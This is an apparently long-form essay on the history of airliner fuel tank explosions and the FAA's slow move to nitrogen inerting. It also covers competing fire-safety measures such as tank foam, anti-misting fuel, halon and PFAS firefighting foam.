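On 17 July 1996, TWA Flight 800 left New York on a hot evening with its centre tank almost empty. Minutes later the tank exploded and the Boeing 747 broke up off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. The NTSB never established what ignited the vapour, though it suspected a fault in the fuel gauge wiring. According to the FAA's *Fuel Tank Protection*, the NTSB said a contributing factor was that aircraft were designed and certified on the assumption that excluding every ignition source was enough to prevent a tank explosion.

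On 13 December 1996, before its investigation had ended, the NTSB sent the FAA four recommendations calling for changes in design and operation to eliminate or greatly reduce explosive vapour. Its suggestions included nitrogen inerting, insulation between the packs and the tank, different fuelling procedures and temperature displays for the crew. In April 1997 the FAA asked for public comment on whether these changes were feasible. Manufacturers and airlines replied in July that fuel systems were already very safe and that changes might bring new risks. They preferred to inspect the fleet's wiring and pumps.

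On 3 March 2001, a Thai Airways 737 blew up at the terminal in Bangkok before its passengers had boarded, killing a flight attendant. Thai investigators thought the most likely ignition source was a fuel pump that had metal shavings inside it and was running in fuel vapour. Boeing's manual told crews not to run the pumps in an empty tank. FlightGlobal argued that a pump that must not run dry should switch off automatically, as those on Airbus aircraft do.

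In all three accidents, it was warmer than 27°C outside, the centre tank was empty or nearly so, and the aircraft was on the ground or had just taken off. The FAA also cites the 1989 bombing of Avianca Flight 203 over Colombia, which killed 107 people. The NTSB found that the bomb left the aircraft structurally sound but punctured the centre tank and ignited the vapour. According to the FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008), a system to reduce flammability or contain a tank fire would have prevented all four explosions.

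### The first working group, 1998

In January 1998 the FAA gave a working group of its rulemaking advisory committee six months to find ways to reduce fuel vapour in tanks. Its members came from regulators, aircraft manufacturers, airlines, oil companies and the pilots' union. The group estimated the cost of a wide range of options for the world fleet over ten years. The exposure figures below are the share of operating time in which a heated centre tank would hold a flammable mixture, which was about 30% with no changes.

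| Option | Remaining exposure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Keep more fuel in the centre tank | 20% | $0.25 billion |
| Insulate the packs | 20% | $0.45 billion |
| Ventilate the space between packs and tank | 5% | $3.5 billion |
| Fill the centre tank with nitrogen at the airport | 1% | $3–4 billion |
| Use fuel with a flash point of 60°C | 1–5% | $15 billion in the US, $60 billion elsewhere |
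| Make nitrogen on board, centre tank only | Under 1% | $32.6 billion |
| Make nitrogen on board, all tanks | Under 1% | $37.3 billion |

The FAA expected fuel tank explosions to cost $2 billion over ten years if nothing changed. Foam inside the centre tank would have cost more than $25 billion over the same period. Only the two cheapest options cost less than the accidents, and they removed just a third of the exposure.

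Limiting onboard nitrogen to the centre tank saved only about an eighth of the cost. The equipment was bulky even for one tank, and none of the aircraft that the group analysed had enough bleed air to supply it. Supplying nitrogen from the airport was much cheaper because the aircraft needed little more than pipes.

The group proposed a 7% limit on exposure to flammable vapour for new aircraft designs, because unheated wing tanks had an excellent record with an exposure of about 5%. For existing aircraft, and for new ones built to existing designs, it recommended only more research, especially on ventilation and airport nitrogen. Hudson, who ran the Aviation Consumer Action Project, a consumer group, was the only member of the advisory committee to oppose the report. Hudson called its recommendations inadequate, as Lopez reported at the time.

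The FAA meanwhile kept working on ignition sources. In May 2001 it issued Special Federal Aviation Regulation 88 (SFAR 88), which required manufacturers to find and correct faults in their fuel systems that could ignite vapour. The FAA (2001) explained that unforeseen failures and a lack of specific maintenance procedures could weaken the original safeguards. The reviews found more than 200 potential ignition sources. A companion rule required new designs to keep flammability to about that of an unheated aluminium wing tank, much as the working group had proposed, but airlines could continue to fly and buy existing designs.

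### The second working group, 2001

The FAA set up another working group in 2000 to study inerting alone, and gave it a year. A Boeing employee and a British Airways employee chaired the group, and about 70 experts put in more than 50,000 hours.

The FAA's instructions, which influenced the answer, defined a tank as inert when its ullage held less than 10% oxygen, unless the group could show otherwise. The full onboard system had to keep every tank inert on the ground and throughout normal flight. The group also considered nitrogen supplied by the airport, onboard equipment that ran only on the ground, and a "hybrid", a smaller onboard system for heated centre tanks. The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Fuel Tank Inerting Harmonization Working Group Final Report* (2001) gives these results for the world fleet from 2005 to 2020, with monetary values discounted to 2005.

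| System | Tanks inerted | Accidents avoided | Benefit | Cost | Cost per dollar of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen from the airport | Heated centre tanks | 0.87 | $0.25 billion | $10.4 billion | $42 |
| Onboard, used only on the ground | Heated centre tanks | 0.77 | $0.22 billion | $11.6 billion | $53 |
| Hybrid, running in flight | Heated centre tanks | 0.91 | $0.26 billion | $9.9 billion | $39 |
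| Full onboard system | All tanks | 1.03 | $0.44 billion | $20.8 billion | $47 |

The group advised against any rule, partly because of the cost. It also found that most existing aircraft lacked the space, bleed air or electrical power for onboard equipment, and that this equipment was unreliable. Using nitrogen from airports would require standard connections and supplies worldwide, which no regulator had the authority to order.

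The benefits were small partly because most members expected SFAR 88 to prevent 75% of future explosions without inerting, though the group did not reach consensus on that figure. The group also worried that nitrogen would suffocate maintenance workers. Extrapolating from American workplace statistics, it forecast 24 to 81 such deaths by 2020, compared with 132 lives saved by airport nitrogen or 253 by the full onboard system. But it admitted it lacked the expertise to judge this risk, and it left these deaths out of the table.

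After the group finished, its FAA member wrote to the chairmen questioning several assumptions. The chairmen redid the calculations and presented them to the parent committee that August, according to the FAA's *Executive Committee of the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; Meeting* (2001). For American airlines, airport nitrogen was originally estimated to cost $50 for each dollar of benefit. The estimate fell to $15 if SFAR 88 prevented only 25% of explosions, inerting took less labour and fewer airports needed equipment. It rose to $73 with pessimistic assumptions.

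Others objected more strongly. Carmody, the acting head of the NTSB, said she was disappointed and questioned the factual basis of the analysis. In a news report reposted on a pilots' forum as *Inert gas fuel system too expensive task force*, Hudson said the costs were inflated and asked whether the industry had too much influence. Moravec, the chairman from Boeing, replied that the group had sought the best expertise it could get. The National Air Disaster Alliance/Foundation, which represents survivors and victims' families and had a seat on the group, filed a formal dissent in March 2002. Its page *Fuel Tank Inerting* still presents the dissent as a turning point.

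The critics had some evidence that the cost estimates were inflated. An earlier study led by the FAA had estimated that airport nitrogen for heated centre tanks in the United States would cost about $800 million over 13 years, while the working group's figure for American airlines was $4.8 billion. The FAA study left out the cost of modifying the aircraft, which accounts for some of the gap. But even under the most favourable assumptions that the chairmen tested, the cost was 15 times the benefit, so correcting inflated estimates would probably not have justified a rule without a cheaper system.

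### A smaller system

The FAA's own engineers developed the cheaper system within about a year. Hickey, who directed the agency's aircraft certification service, told Smithsonian magazine that they had made progress by challenging assumptions. Everybody had thought that the oxygen in a tank must fall to about 9%, the level the military used, but the FAA tested 12% and found that it worked.

That should not have been a great surprise, because tanker engineers had used limiting oxygen concentrations of about 11 to 12% for similar vapours since at least 1972. Air forces need more margin because incendiary bullets are a much stronger ignition source than a faulty wire.

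By the mixing formula used for ships' tanks, bringing air down to the higher limit of 12% oxygen takes 0.56 tank volumes of pure nitrogen, a third less than the 0.85 needed to reach 9%. The higher limit also allows the nitrogen to be less pure.

The engineers dropped two other demands by protecting only the heated centre tank and accepting that it might occasionally be flammable. Ivor Thomas, an FAA fuel systems specialist, proposed the simplified design, according to the agency's *Fuel Tank Inerting*.

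Bleed air leaves the engine hot and under pressure. A heat exchanger cools it from about 177°C to 82°C, the temperature at which the separator works best, and a filter removes dust and oil. The air then enters three aluminium tubes, each about a metre long and packed with hollow fibres as thin as a hair. Oxygen passes through the walls of the fibres more easily than nitrogen does, and the system vents it overboard. The gas that reaches the far end is mostly nitrogen, and a pipe carries it to the tank. The pressure of the bleed air pushes it through the system, so no compressor is needed. The prototype weighed less than 200 pounds.

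Fuel tanks are hardest to keep inert during descent. They have vents that let the pressure inside follow the pressure outside, so air flows in as the aircraft descends. At 35,000 feet the pressure is about a quarter of that at sea level. If a tank had 2% oxygen at that height and received no nitrogen on the way down, three-quarters of the gas in it at landing would be fresh air, and the oxygen would have risen to about 16%. The system therefore feeds nitrogen into the tank slowly during climb and cruise, then faster during descent, which keeps the oxygen between 9 and 12% at landing. A tank that is inert at landing can stay inert at the gate, so the aircraft doesn't need nitrogen trucks or a compressor running between flights.

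The FAA flight-tested the system on an Airbus A320 and then on a 747 that NASA used to carry the space shuttle. Boeing developed its own version, which the FAA certified in 2005. The FAA's *Proposed Special Conditions* (2005) for the 737 already contained the main standard of the later rule, that the centre tank should be flammable for no more than 3% of operating time. Boeing planned to install the system on all its new aircraft before any rule required it.

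Defense Daily was less impressed. It pointed out that the FAA was using the same membrane technology as Boeing's 1983 patent, without a storage bottle and with less protection. Membranes may have improved in those twenty years, and the 2001 group had asked for better ones, but Hickey attributed the breakthrough to the change in the oxygen target. If he was right, somebody could have built a system like this years earlier if anyone had asked for one that didn't have to meet combat requirements.

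The FAA's cost estimate fell to $808 million for the American fleet over 49 years, including $313 million for retrofits (Werfelman, *Blast-free fuel tanks*, 2006). By the final rule it had risen to about $1 billion. Comparing these sums with the $20.8 billion estimated in 2001 exaggerates the improvement, because the earlier figure covered every tank on airliners worldwide. The 2001 hybrid system, at $9.9 billion, is a closer match. If American airlines' share of that was about 46%, the same as for airport nitrogen, they would have paid around $4.5 billion. On that rough comparison, the new design cut the cost to between a quarter and a fifth of what it had been.

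### Faults that the reviews missed

The cheaper system made a rule possible, but the FAA still had to show that SFAR 88 was not enough. The Air Transport Association, which represented US airlines, argued that SFAR 88's ignition controls alone could reduce explosions to fewer than one in a billion flight hours, the usual standard for critical aircraft systems. The FAA first estimated the rate before TWA 800 at one explosion in 60 million hours, but lowered it to one in 100 million after Boeing and others persuaded it that the first figure was too high. From that rate, SFAR 88 had to prevent 90% of explosions to meet the standard, which was the effectiveness the association claimed. Airbus suggested 75 to 90%.

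The FAA assumed 50%, largely because of what had turned up after manufacturers finished their reviews:

- Lightning could cause sparks at the fuel gauge probes inside the tanks of the Airbus A320.
- A badly fitted screw in an A320 fuel pump could fall into the electrical windings, ignite vapour and leave a hole for the flame to escape through.
- A Boeing 777 flew for more than 30 days with an open hole between its centre tank and the wheel well, where the brakes can get hot enough to ignite vapour.
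- On a Boeing 727, the protective sleeves that mechanics had added to fuel pump wiring wore out early. A wing tank exploded on the ground at Bangalore in May 2006, though nobody was hurt.
- A new fuel pump, designed to meet the strictest requirements of SFAR 88, produced an electrical arc during a certification test.

The Bangalore explosion is the most telling of these, because the sleeves were a safety measure against sparks. The FAA also learned in 2008 that mechanics had not properly carried out a wiring repair ordered for the MD-80, so some aircraft were flying without it. The agency concluded that it would probably never find and remove every ignition source.

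This conclusion was sound, but it does not establish the figure of 50%, because a list of faults does not show how many would have led to an explosion. Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, thought 50% reasonable and 75% too optimistic. The FAA used a range of 25 to 75%.

Airbus also objected that none of its aircraft had suffered a fuel tank explosion. It said its air-conditioning packs had ventilation that spread the heat, and the fuel systems that had exploded were at least a decade older in design. The FAA answered that Airbus and Boeing both put packs under the tank, bought pumps from the same suppliers and ran gauge wiring alongside high-power cables. Airbus aircraft had also flown far fewer hours. According to Werfelman, the FAA expected its proposal to prevent four accidents and 546 deaths in 50 years, while Airbus expected it to prevent 0.67 accidents and 31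 deaths.

Airbus added that nitrogen would suffocate 1.4 to 4.7 workers a year, and that these deaths could outweigh the lives saved. The 2001 group had produced the same range for worldwide inerting, but said it was not competent to assess the risk.

### What the 2008 rule required

The rule, published on 21 July 2008, limits how often a tank may be flammable but does not require airlines to use nitrogen. It also allows equipment that prevents damage if the vapour ignites, such as foam. A tank that is flammable for more than 7% of operating time counts as high-risk. If it is a centre tank that normally runs empty, its owner must reduce the figure to 3%, both as a fleet average and during ground operations, take-off and climb on days above 27°C.

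An aircraft may occasionally fly with a broken inerting system. Time when the tank is flammable because the system is broken may account for at most 1.8 percentage points of the 3%, and the same cap applies separately to time when the tank is flammable with the system running. The FAA estimated that on a warm day an unprotected heated centre tank is flammable for about half of the climb, and a compliant one for less than 0.5% of it. A yearly average would hide much of this improvement, which comes when the three accidents show it matters most.

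The rule covered about 2,700 existing aircraft and 2,300 future ones. The FAA had estimated 3,800 existing aircraft when it announced its plans in 2004, and more than 3,200 in 2005. The number fell partly because the FAA excused manufacturers from designing kits for aircraft built before 1992. These would be more than 25 years old by the deadline, and the FAA expected airlines to retire most of them or turn them into freighters. Waiting therefore made the rule cheaper, but it also kept passengers flying in unprotected aircraft for longer.

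Manufacturers had two years to design the retrofit, and airlines had nine years, until the end of 2017, to complete it. An airline could get an extra year if it agreed to cool its parked aircraft with air from the terminal where available, so that crews could leave the air-conditioning packs off. After the deadline, an aircraft with an unprotected high-risk tank could not carry passengers.

The 2008 rule still allowed aircraft without inerting to carry cargo. Freight airlines argued that they flew mostly at night, when it is cooler, and made only one or two round trips a day. Pilots' unions replied that a pilot's life was worth the same whether the aircraft carried passengers or cargo, and the NTSB noted that cargo aircraft also fly over cities. The FAA said nobody had given it data to justify a retrofit, so it did not require one for existing freighters. It did require protection on newly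 built freighters, and it barred airlines from removing or disabling the system when they converted a passenger aircraft to carry cargo.

The NTSB also wanted every wing tank included, because wing tanks had exploded too. The FAA reviewed the nine known cases and found that five involved the old volatile fuel, three followed engine fires that had heated the wing, and one happened during maintenance. No explosion in an ordinary aluminium wing tank with modern fuel had killed anyone. That is a good reason to leave those tanks out, but it doesn't apply to carbon-fibre composite wings, which hold heat in. The Boeing 787 has composite wings, and Boeing gave it inerting for all its tanks.

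### Europe and the record since

The European Aviation Safety Agency told the FAA that the rule was premature and that the risk needed more research. It also objected to the exemption for cargo aircraft, because it saw no reason to treat them differently. Europe later limited flammability in new aircraft but did not require airlines to retrofit old ones, because it judged that inerting was still not worth the cost. The FAA's retrofit requirement applied to foreign airlines only when they flew aircraft registered in the United States. As a result, in 2018 a US-registered A320 could have an inerted centre tank while an A320 of the same age registered elsewhere did not.

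No airliner has had a fatal centre tank explosion since the one at Bangkok in 2001. Inerting cannot explain much of the early part of that record, because hardly any airliners had it before 2008 and American airlines had until the end of 2017 to finish fitting it. Better wiring, better pumps and luck may have helped. The FAA expected its 2008 rule to prevent only one or two accidents in 35 years, so a decade without an explosion was more likely than not even without the rule.

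## Which fixes had faults of their own?

Nitrogen was one of several proposals for stopping aircraft fires. Air forces had been packing fuel tanks with plastic foam since the late 1960s, and in 1984 the FAA crashed an airliner to test a fuel meant to resist fire on impact. Airlines adopted neither, for mostly sound reasons. Halon gas and a new kind of firefighting foam met much less resistance, but governments later restricted both because of the damage they do away from the fire. People who argue for delay can cite these four cases, as well as the workers whom inert gas has suffocated.

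### Foam in the fuel tank

Explosion-suppression foam is almost entirely empty space. The coarse kind has about 15 connected pores to the inch, so fuel flows through it to the pumps. *Foam* (1998), by a task group of the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, explains that the plastic absorbs heat around a spark and breaks up the pressure waves that run ahead of a flame. With volatile fuels, the foam also makes the vapour richer, which can push the mixture above its upper flammable limit. Some vapour may still burn, but the pressure stays low enough for the tank to survive.

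The foam has to fill most of the tank. At the pressure typical of an airliner's tank, an explosion raises the pressure by 2.5 pounds per square inch (psi) if 10% of the space is left empty, by 6 psi if 20% is left empty, and by 28 psi if 60% is left empty with a finer foam. Most airliner tanks could probably withstand a rise of 6 psi. Only strong tanks, such as those in the wings of the F-15 fighter, can use less foam to save weight.

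The U.S. Air Force began using foam in aircraft fuel tanks in the late 1960s, but the first material broke down in moisture. Its replacement, blue foam, resisted water better but conducted electricity so poorly that it built up static charges of more than 10,000 volts. Fires soon broke out inside the tanks of A-10 attack aircraft and C-130 transports. Manufacturers then developed a conductive foam, which the Air Force and the Navy adopted.

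The static fires were unplanned full-scale tests of the foam, and they are the best evidence that it works. Mechanics found signs of thousands of these fires in the C-130 fleet, often only when they removed the foam and saw that it was singed. No aircraft was lost, and the few that suffered real damage had badly fitted or missing foam.

Racing cars use the same material. *fuel cell foam in tank*, a thread on a forum for amateur aircraft builders, mentions two further advantages in racing. The foam stops fuel from sloshing away from the pump in corners, and it slows the leak from a split tank.

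### Why airlines refused it

Foam takes up 2.5% of a tank's volume, and up to 2.5% of the fuel clings to it and never reaches the engines. McDonnell Douglas was already looking for ways to reduce these penalties in 1971, in Malmberg and Wiggins's study *Advanced Flame Arrestor Materials and Techniques for Fuel Tank Protection*. The 1998 task group estimated the penalties for airliners with foam in a heated centre tank.

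| Aircraft size | Fuel capacity lost | Weight added | Cost to retrofit | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,250 gallons | 8,532 lb | $391,000 | $1,584,000 |
| Medium | 500 gallons | 3,413 lb | $187,000 | $653,000 |
| Small | 150 gallons | 1,024 lb | $64,000 | $120,000 |

Foam also makes maintenance harder. A C-130 needs 1,540 separately shaped pieces and a P-3 patrol aircraft needs 1,388. To reach a faulty pump, mechanics drain the tank and ventilate it for longer than usual, and they will probably need respirators. They take out the foam blocks, wrap them if they will be out for long, and keep them in a special store because they are soaked in fuel. The group preferred that mechanics not wear pure cotton, because cotton rubbing against the foam leaves debris, mostly from the clothes. Dirt and crumbs of foam can end up in the engines, and the group knew of one P-3 engine that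 had shut down because of this.

This extra work accounted for only $39,000 of the yearly cost on a large aircraft. The group attributed $1,456,000 to lost revenue from passengers and cargo the aircraft would have to leave behind. It got this figure by assuming that every aircraft flew long flights at the limit of either its weight or its fuel capacity. Many flights are well below both limits, and the centre tanks that exploded at Manila, New York and Bangkok were empty or nearly empty.

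The assumption matters because lost revenue made up about 90% of the yearly cost across the world fleet. At the group's 7% interest rate, its yearly figures add up to its published total of more than $25 billion over ten years. Without any lost revenue, the same calculation gives about $3.6 billion, which is still more than the $2 billion that the FAA expected explosions to cost over the decade. The group exaggerated the cost of foam, but a fairer estimate would probably have led to the same decision.

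Foam also might not have made flying safer overall. The group judged that foam would have worked in four of the explosions in the period it studied and might have worked in four more. But if aircraft with foam carry less fuel, airlines may need extra flights or fuel stops. The group assumed these would add 1% to the 317 million departures in the record. At 1.6 aircraft destroyed per million departures, that comes to about five additional accidents.

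The 1% was a guess, and it fits badly with the cost estimate, because an airline cannot both turn passengers away and put on extra flights to carry them. The group also compared all accidents that destroy an aircraft, including those in which everyone survives, with explosions that can kill everyone on board. Still, a regulator could hardly order airlines to spend billions on a measure that might cause about as many accidents as it prevented.

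The FAA's 2008 rule permits foam, but by then airlines had a better choice in the agency's much lighter nitrogen system. The remaining buyers were private owners. AIN's *Explosion-suppressant foam now for business a/c* (2008) reported that a supplier was offering foam for Boeing business jets at about $60,000 a tank, with 600 pounds of added weight. The supplier stressed that foam has no moving parts to fail and needs no attention from the crew. The added weight also matters less on a business jet, which seldom has to leave paying passengers behind to compensate for it.

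### A fuel that would not turn to mist

Foam and nitrogen protect an aircraft whose tanks are intact. Many more people die when a tank tears open in a crash they could otherwise have survived. The FAA estimated that the resulting fires killed about 135 people a year worldwide. The four tank explosions it later used to justify the inerting rule killed 346 people in twelve years.

In these crashes the aircraft is usually still moving when the fuel escapes. The air breaks the fuel into a fine mist, which a hot engine or a spark can ignite even if the liquid itself is too cool to burn. The flame then spreads back through the mist to the aircraft.

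From 1964 the FAA experimented with fuel thickened into a gel, which resisted fire well but was hard to pump through an aircraft. The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a British government laboratory, began work in 1967, mainly on additives that stop fuel from forming a mist. AGARD's *Aircraft Fire Safety* (1975), the record of a NATO conference, describes how the laboratory narrowed hundreds of candidate fuels to fewer than ten. For the harshest tests it put 45 litres of fuel on a rocket sled, stopped the sled abruptly and let the fuel spill over 36 open flames. FM-9, a polymer from the British company ICI, was the best additive overall.

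Anti-misting kerosene, a fuel containing 0.3% of the additive FM-9 by weight, thickens when fast air hits it and breaks into large drops that are hard to ignite. Yaffee's *Antimisting Fuel Research and Development for Commercial Aircraft*, a 1986 summary for the FAA, reports that the agency ran more than 300 tests in which it spilled the fuel from a wing section into a stream of air. FM-9 prevented fireballs at speeds up to 150 knots and gave partial protection up to 200. Catapult crashes of old military aircraft produced similar results.

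The additive, FM-9, prevented fuel from forming the fine spray that a jet engine needs to burn it efficiently. Each engine therefore needed a device called a degrader, which broke up the polymer on its way from the tank. Degraders used energy and added weight. Crews also had to mix in the additive as they fuelled the aircraft, and keep out water, which could produce a sticky white deposit. Gels formed on some filters. Yaffee regarded all these problems as solvable, but they would have affected every airport and every engine.

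### The crash at Edwards

On 1 December 1984, the FAA and NASA tested the fuel by crashing a Boeing 720, a four-engined jet, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. A pilot on the ground flew the aircraft by remote control. It carried rows of dummies and more than 11,000 gallons of the treated fuel. NASA's *Controlled Impact Demonstration* (2009) says it took more than four years to set up impact conditions that the FAA considered survivable.

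The plan was to land with the wheels up at about 150 knots, wings level and nose straight ahead. Steel cutters fixed in the ground would slice open the wings and release the fuel. The FAA's *Summary Report--Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration Program* (1987) reports that the aircraft instead drifted to the right near the ground, and the pilot's corrections set it rolling from side to side. The left outer engine struck first, 410 feet short of the target, with the nose pointing 13 degrees to the left.

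The aircraft slid into the cutters at an angle. One cutter went into the inner right engine and stopped it within a third of a turn. A fire started a tenth of a second later, fed by oil, hydraulic fluid and fuel that had already been through the degrader. Fuel from the torn wing poured onto the broken engine, which shielded the fuel from the wind and kept it close to the flames for longer than planned.

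Fire covered the fuselage for nine seconds and then died down, leaving the painted markings legible. But the cutters had also sliced into the fuselage. Burning fuel entered through the holes, spread up through the cabin floor and eventually destroyed the aircraft.

The FAA argued that the test had been unlucky. It reviewed about 700 accidents from a 20-year period and found no survivable accident with all the critical features of this crash. It concluded that the fuel would very probably have prevented the fire if the aircraft had come down as planned.

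This defence is weaker than it sounds, because any accident is unique if described in enough detail, and a safety fuel has to cope with crashes that depart slightly from the plan. Experienced people had also spent years arranging this crash to favour the fuel. Still, the brief fire and undamaged paint suggest that the additive had some effect. Nobody crashed a second Boeing 720 with ordinary fuel, so we can't tell how much. *Intentionally crashing a Boeing* (2016), in the aviation magazine Air Facts, calls the experiment "bold but ill-conceived", which seems fair for a test that depended on one landing.

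Later ground tests also showed that if the treated fuel was drawn into an engine's exhaust, the violent flow could break it into an extremely fine mist that ignited easily.

In October 1985 about 150 specialists met in Virginia to discuss what to do next. The FAA's *Proceedings of Fuel Safety Workshop* (1985) records that Blake, a senior FAA engineer, said the protection had not been good enough for the agency to proceed with a rule. Congressman Mineta, who chaired the House aviation subcommittee, read from a letter in which the head of the FAA called the fuel "not practical for day-to-day airline operation in the foreseeable future". Yaffee estimated that the fuel would add 2 to 3% to ticket prices, and the FAA's economic studies found that the benefits were small by comparison.

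The FAA did not propose a rule for the fuel. It had meanwhile ordered more modest protection against cabin fires, including seat cushions that burn less easily, floor markings that passengers can follow through smoke, and more extinguishers and smoke detectors. These measures leave the fuel as flammable as before but give people more time to get out, and none requires a new system in every engine.

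### Halon

Many aircraft extinguishers contained halon, a family of gases that contain bromine. In a fire the molecules break up, and the bromine interrupts the reactions that keep the flame going. About 5% halon 1301 in the air puts out most fires, and people can breathe that much for a few minutes. It leaves no residue on electronics. From the 1960s, airlines, armed forces and the owners of computer rooms readily adopted it.

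Bromine also destroys ozone very effectively. Weight for weight, halon 1301 does about ten times as much damage to the ozone layer as CFC-11, the refrigerant and spray-can gas used as the standard for comparison. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone, developed countries stopped producing halon for general use at the end of 1993, and developing countries stopped by 2010. Aviation has relied largely on recycled halon since then.

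The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for aviation, has set deadlines that bar halon from new airliners or new airliner designs, depending on where in the aircraft it is used. The European Union has also set dates after which no aircraft under its rules may use halon.

| Where the halon is | International rule: no halon in | EU end date, set in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Lavatory waste bins | Aircraft built from the end of 2011 | End of 2020 |
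| Hand-held extinguishers | Aircraft built from the end of 2018 | End of 2025 |
| Engines | Designs submitted from the end of 2014 | End of 2040 |
| Cargo holds | Designs submitted from late November 2024 | End of 2040 |

Under the international rule, manufacturers can still deliver new airliners with halon in the engines and cargo hold if the design is old enough.

Finding a substitute for halon has taken so long because halon is light, works in the cold and is fairly safe for people, and most alternatives lack at least one of these qualities. Cargo holds are the hardest case because a substitute has to control a smouldering fire for hours and also cope with the explosion when an aerosol can bursts. In FAA tests in 2004, two promising gases made that explosion more violent when there was too little of them to prevent it. One of them, 2-BTP, later became the usual replacement in hand-held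 extinguishers, but American regulators did not clear it for aircraft until 2016.

Several halon substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases. Both 2-BTP and Novec 1230, a fluid that many computer rooms adopted in place of halon, count as PFAS under the broadest definition of that chemical group. This classification is now causing a second, larger withdrawal.

### Firefighting foam

PFAS are synthetic chemicals with very strong bonds between carbon and fluorine. They make excellent firefighting foam because they help a film of water spread over burning fuel and seal in the vapour. The U.S. Navy and 3M developed this foam in the 1960s. After a fire on the aircraft carrier *Forrestal* killed 134 sailors in July 1967, the Navy soon adopted the foam throughout its fleet. Airports, refineries and fire brigades followed.

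The same strong bonds keep PFAS from breaking down in soil, water or the body. In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one of them, PFOA, as a cause of cancer in humans, and another, PFOS, as a possible cause. The American limit for each in drinking water, set in 2024, is four parts per trillion. The U.S. military has had to investigate more than 700 of its sites for contamination. Much of it came from crews spraying foam onto the ground year after year in training exercises and equipment tests.

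Foams without fluorine now exist, and the American military published a standard for them in January 2023. They generally put out a fuel fire more slowly than the old fluorinated foam, or crews must use more foam and apply it more carefully. They also don't mix well with the old foam, so users who switch have to clean or replace tanks and pipes.

PFAS foam is being withdrawn, but the process is incomplete. A 2019 law told the American military to stop using it on land by October 2024, allowed extensions until October 2026, and exempted ships at sea. The European Union adopted a general restriction in October 2025 and is phasing it in over up to ten years. IMO has banned foam containing PFOS from new ships since the start of 2026, and existing ships must remove such foam by their first survey after that date. The ban does not cover other PFAS.

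### Suffocation

Inert gas can kill anyone who breathes it. People feel the urge to breathe when carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, and a person breathing nitrogen still exhales carbon dioxide normally. Someone who enters a tank of nitrogen may therefore notice nothing before collapsing, and a colleague who goes in to help can collapse too. In November 2005 two men died this way at a refinery in Delaware, where workers had filled a reactor with nitrogen. One was apparently trying to retrieve a roll of tape from the reactor, and the other went in after him.

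The U.S. Chemical Safety Board counted 80 deaths from nitrogen in American workplaces between 1992 and 2002. Not all of them involved inerting; some people died because someone had connected a breathing mask to the wrong pipe.

Engineers at Kennedy Space Center had filled a rear compartment of the space shuttle *Columbia* with nitrogen to prevent a fire when technicians entered it in March 1981. Two of them died. Flight International reported that the 1998 working group thought onboard nitrogen in airliners could put maintenance staff at risk, and Airbus later predicted that it would cause 1.4 to 4.7 deaths a year worldwide.

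Next to the Safety Board's figures, that prediction looks high. It amounts to between a fifth and two-thirds of all the nitrogen deaths the Board counted each year in American industry, and it concerns tanks that mechanics already had to ventilate because of the fuel vapour. Ships offer a similar lesson. In 2007 three crew members of the *Viking Islay*, a rescue vessel in the North Sea, died in a locker for the anchor chain, where rusting steel had used up the oxygen. There was no inert gas on board to blame. Crews need to test the air in any closed space before they enter it, and inerting makes a mistake more dangerous but adds little to the work. (Low-oxygen air in buildings is a milder hazard, since it still contains most of the usual oxygen.)

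### What could people have known?

Suffocation was the easiest of these dangers to foresee, and anyone who approved an inerting system could plan for it.

The Air Force could also have found the faults in its foam before installing it. A test in hot, damp air would have shown that the first material broke down, and later foams had to pass such a test. The static problem is harder to excuse, because blue foam arrived in the mid-1970s, several years after Shell had traced the supertanker explosions to static. An electrical test of a sample would have shown how poorly the foam conducted. The FAA found the exhaust problem with anti-misting fuel in ground tests that it could have run before the crash. In all these cases, a few more years of testing would have been worthwhile, which supports the argument for caution.

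Halon was different because, when airlines first installed it, nobody had reason to suspect that a fire-extinguishing gas could damage the upper atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Molina and Rowland showed that chlorine from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone, and in 1975 Wofsy, McElroy and Yung warned that bromine could do the same. That same year, the NATO conference that discussed FM-9 listed further evidence of halon's effectiveness among its highlights. Both groups were right, but more fire tests would not have revealed the danger to ozone. Delaying halon's adoption would have helped only by keeping less of it in use until atmospheric chemists discovered that danger.

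Evidence about PFAS appeared at about the same time but reached fewer people. In 1975 two university scientists, Guy and Taves, told 3M they had found fluorine compounds in blood from ordinary American donors. The company soon found much higher levels in its own workers. It kept making PFOS until it announced a withdrawal in 2000.

The Navy had good reason to keep the foam on its carriers after the *Forrestal* fire, whatever the blood tests showed, but much less reason to spray it in training. If 3M had published its findings in the 1970s, armed forces and airports could have practised with something else and saved the PFAS foam for real fires. That would have avoided much of the pollution with little loss of safety.

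## Why is low-oxygen air rare in buildings?

Low-oxygen air is a mild form of inerting for rooms that people sometimes enter. A machine continuously adds nitrogen to hold the oxygen at about 15%, a level at which a healthy person can work for a few hours. The first systems date from the 1990s, according to Nuclear Engineering International. *Advantages and challenges with using hypoxic air venting as fire protection* (Nilsson and Van Hees, 2014), a review requested by Sweden's nuclear regulator, cites an estimate of about 500 installations.

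The main obstacle is that air people can safely breathe often still contains enough oxygen to feed a fire.

### Thin air and diluted air

The body responds to the pressure of oxygen, which is oxygen's share of the air multiplied by the total air pressure. At sea level, air with 15% oxygen has about the same oxygen pressure as ordinary air at 2,700 metres, where the total pressure is 28% lower. Many people live or ski at that height.

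They can also light fires there, because a flame depends mostly on the proportion of oxygen in the air, which is the same at any altitude. Ordinary air contains about 3.8 molecules of nitrogen and other inert gas for each molecule of oxygen, while air with 15% oxygen contains 5.7. The flame has to heat the extra gas, so it burns cooler and spreads less easily. Pressure also has some effect. Nilsson and Van Hees describe an experiment in which cardboard boxes burned more slowly at 3,650 metres than near sea level.

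Lowering oxygen to 15% weakens a fire more often than it prevents one. In one laboratory test in the review, acrylic plastic under a radiant heater gave off only 15 to 20% less heat at 15% oxygen than in ordinary air.

### How the thresholds were set

The designer of a low-oxygen system starts from the ignition threshold of the materials in the room. The ISO standard *Oxygen reduction systems for fire prevention* (2019) defines this as the highest oxygen level at which a material cannot ignite under set test conditions. If the room holds several materials, the lowest threshold applies. The designer then subtracts a safety margin of 0.75 percentage points under the ISO standard, or 1 point under the older German one.

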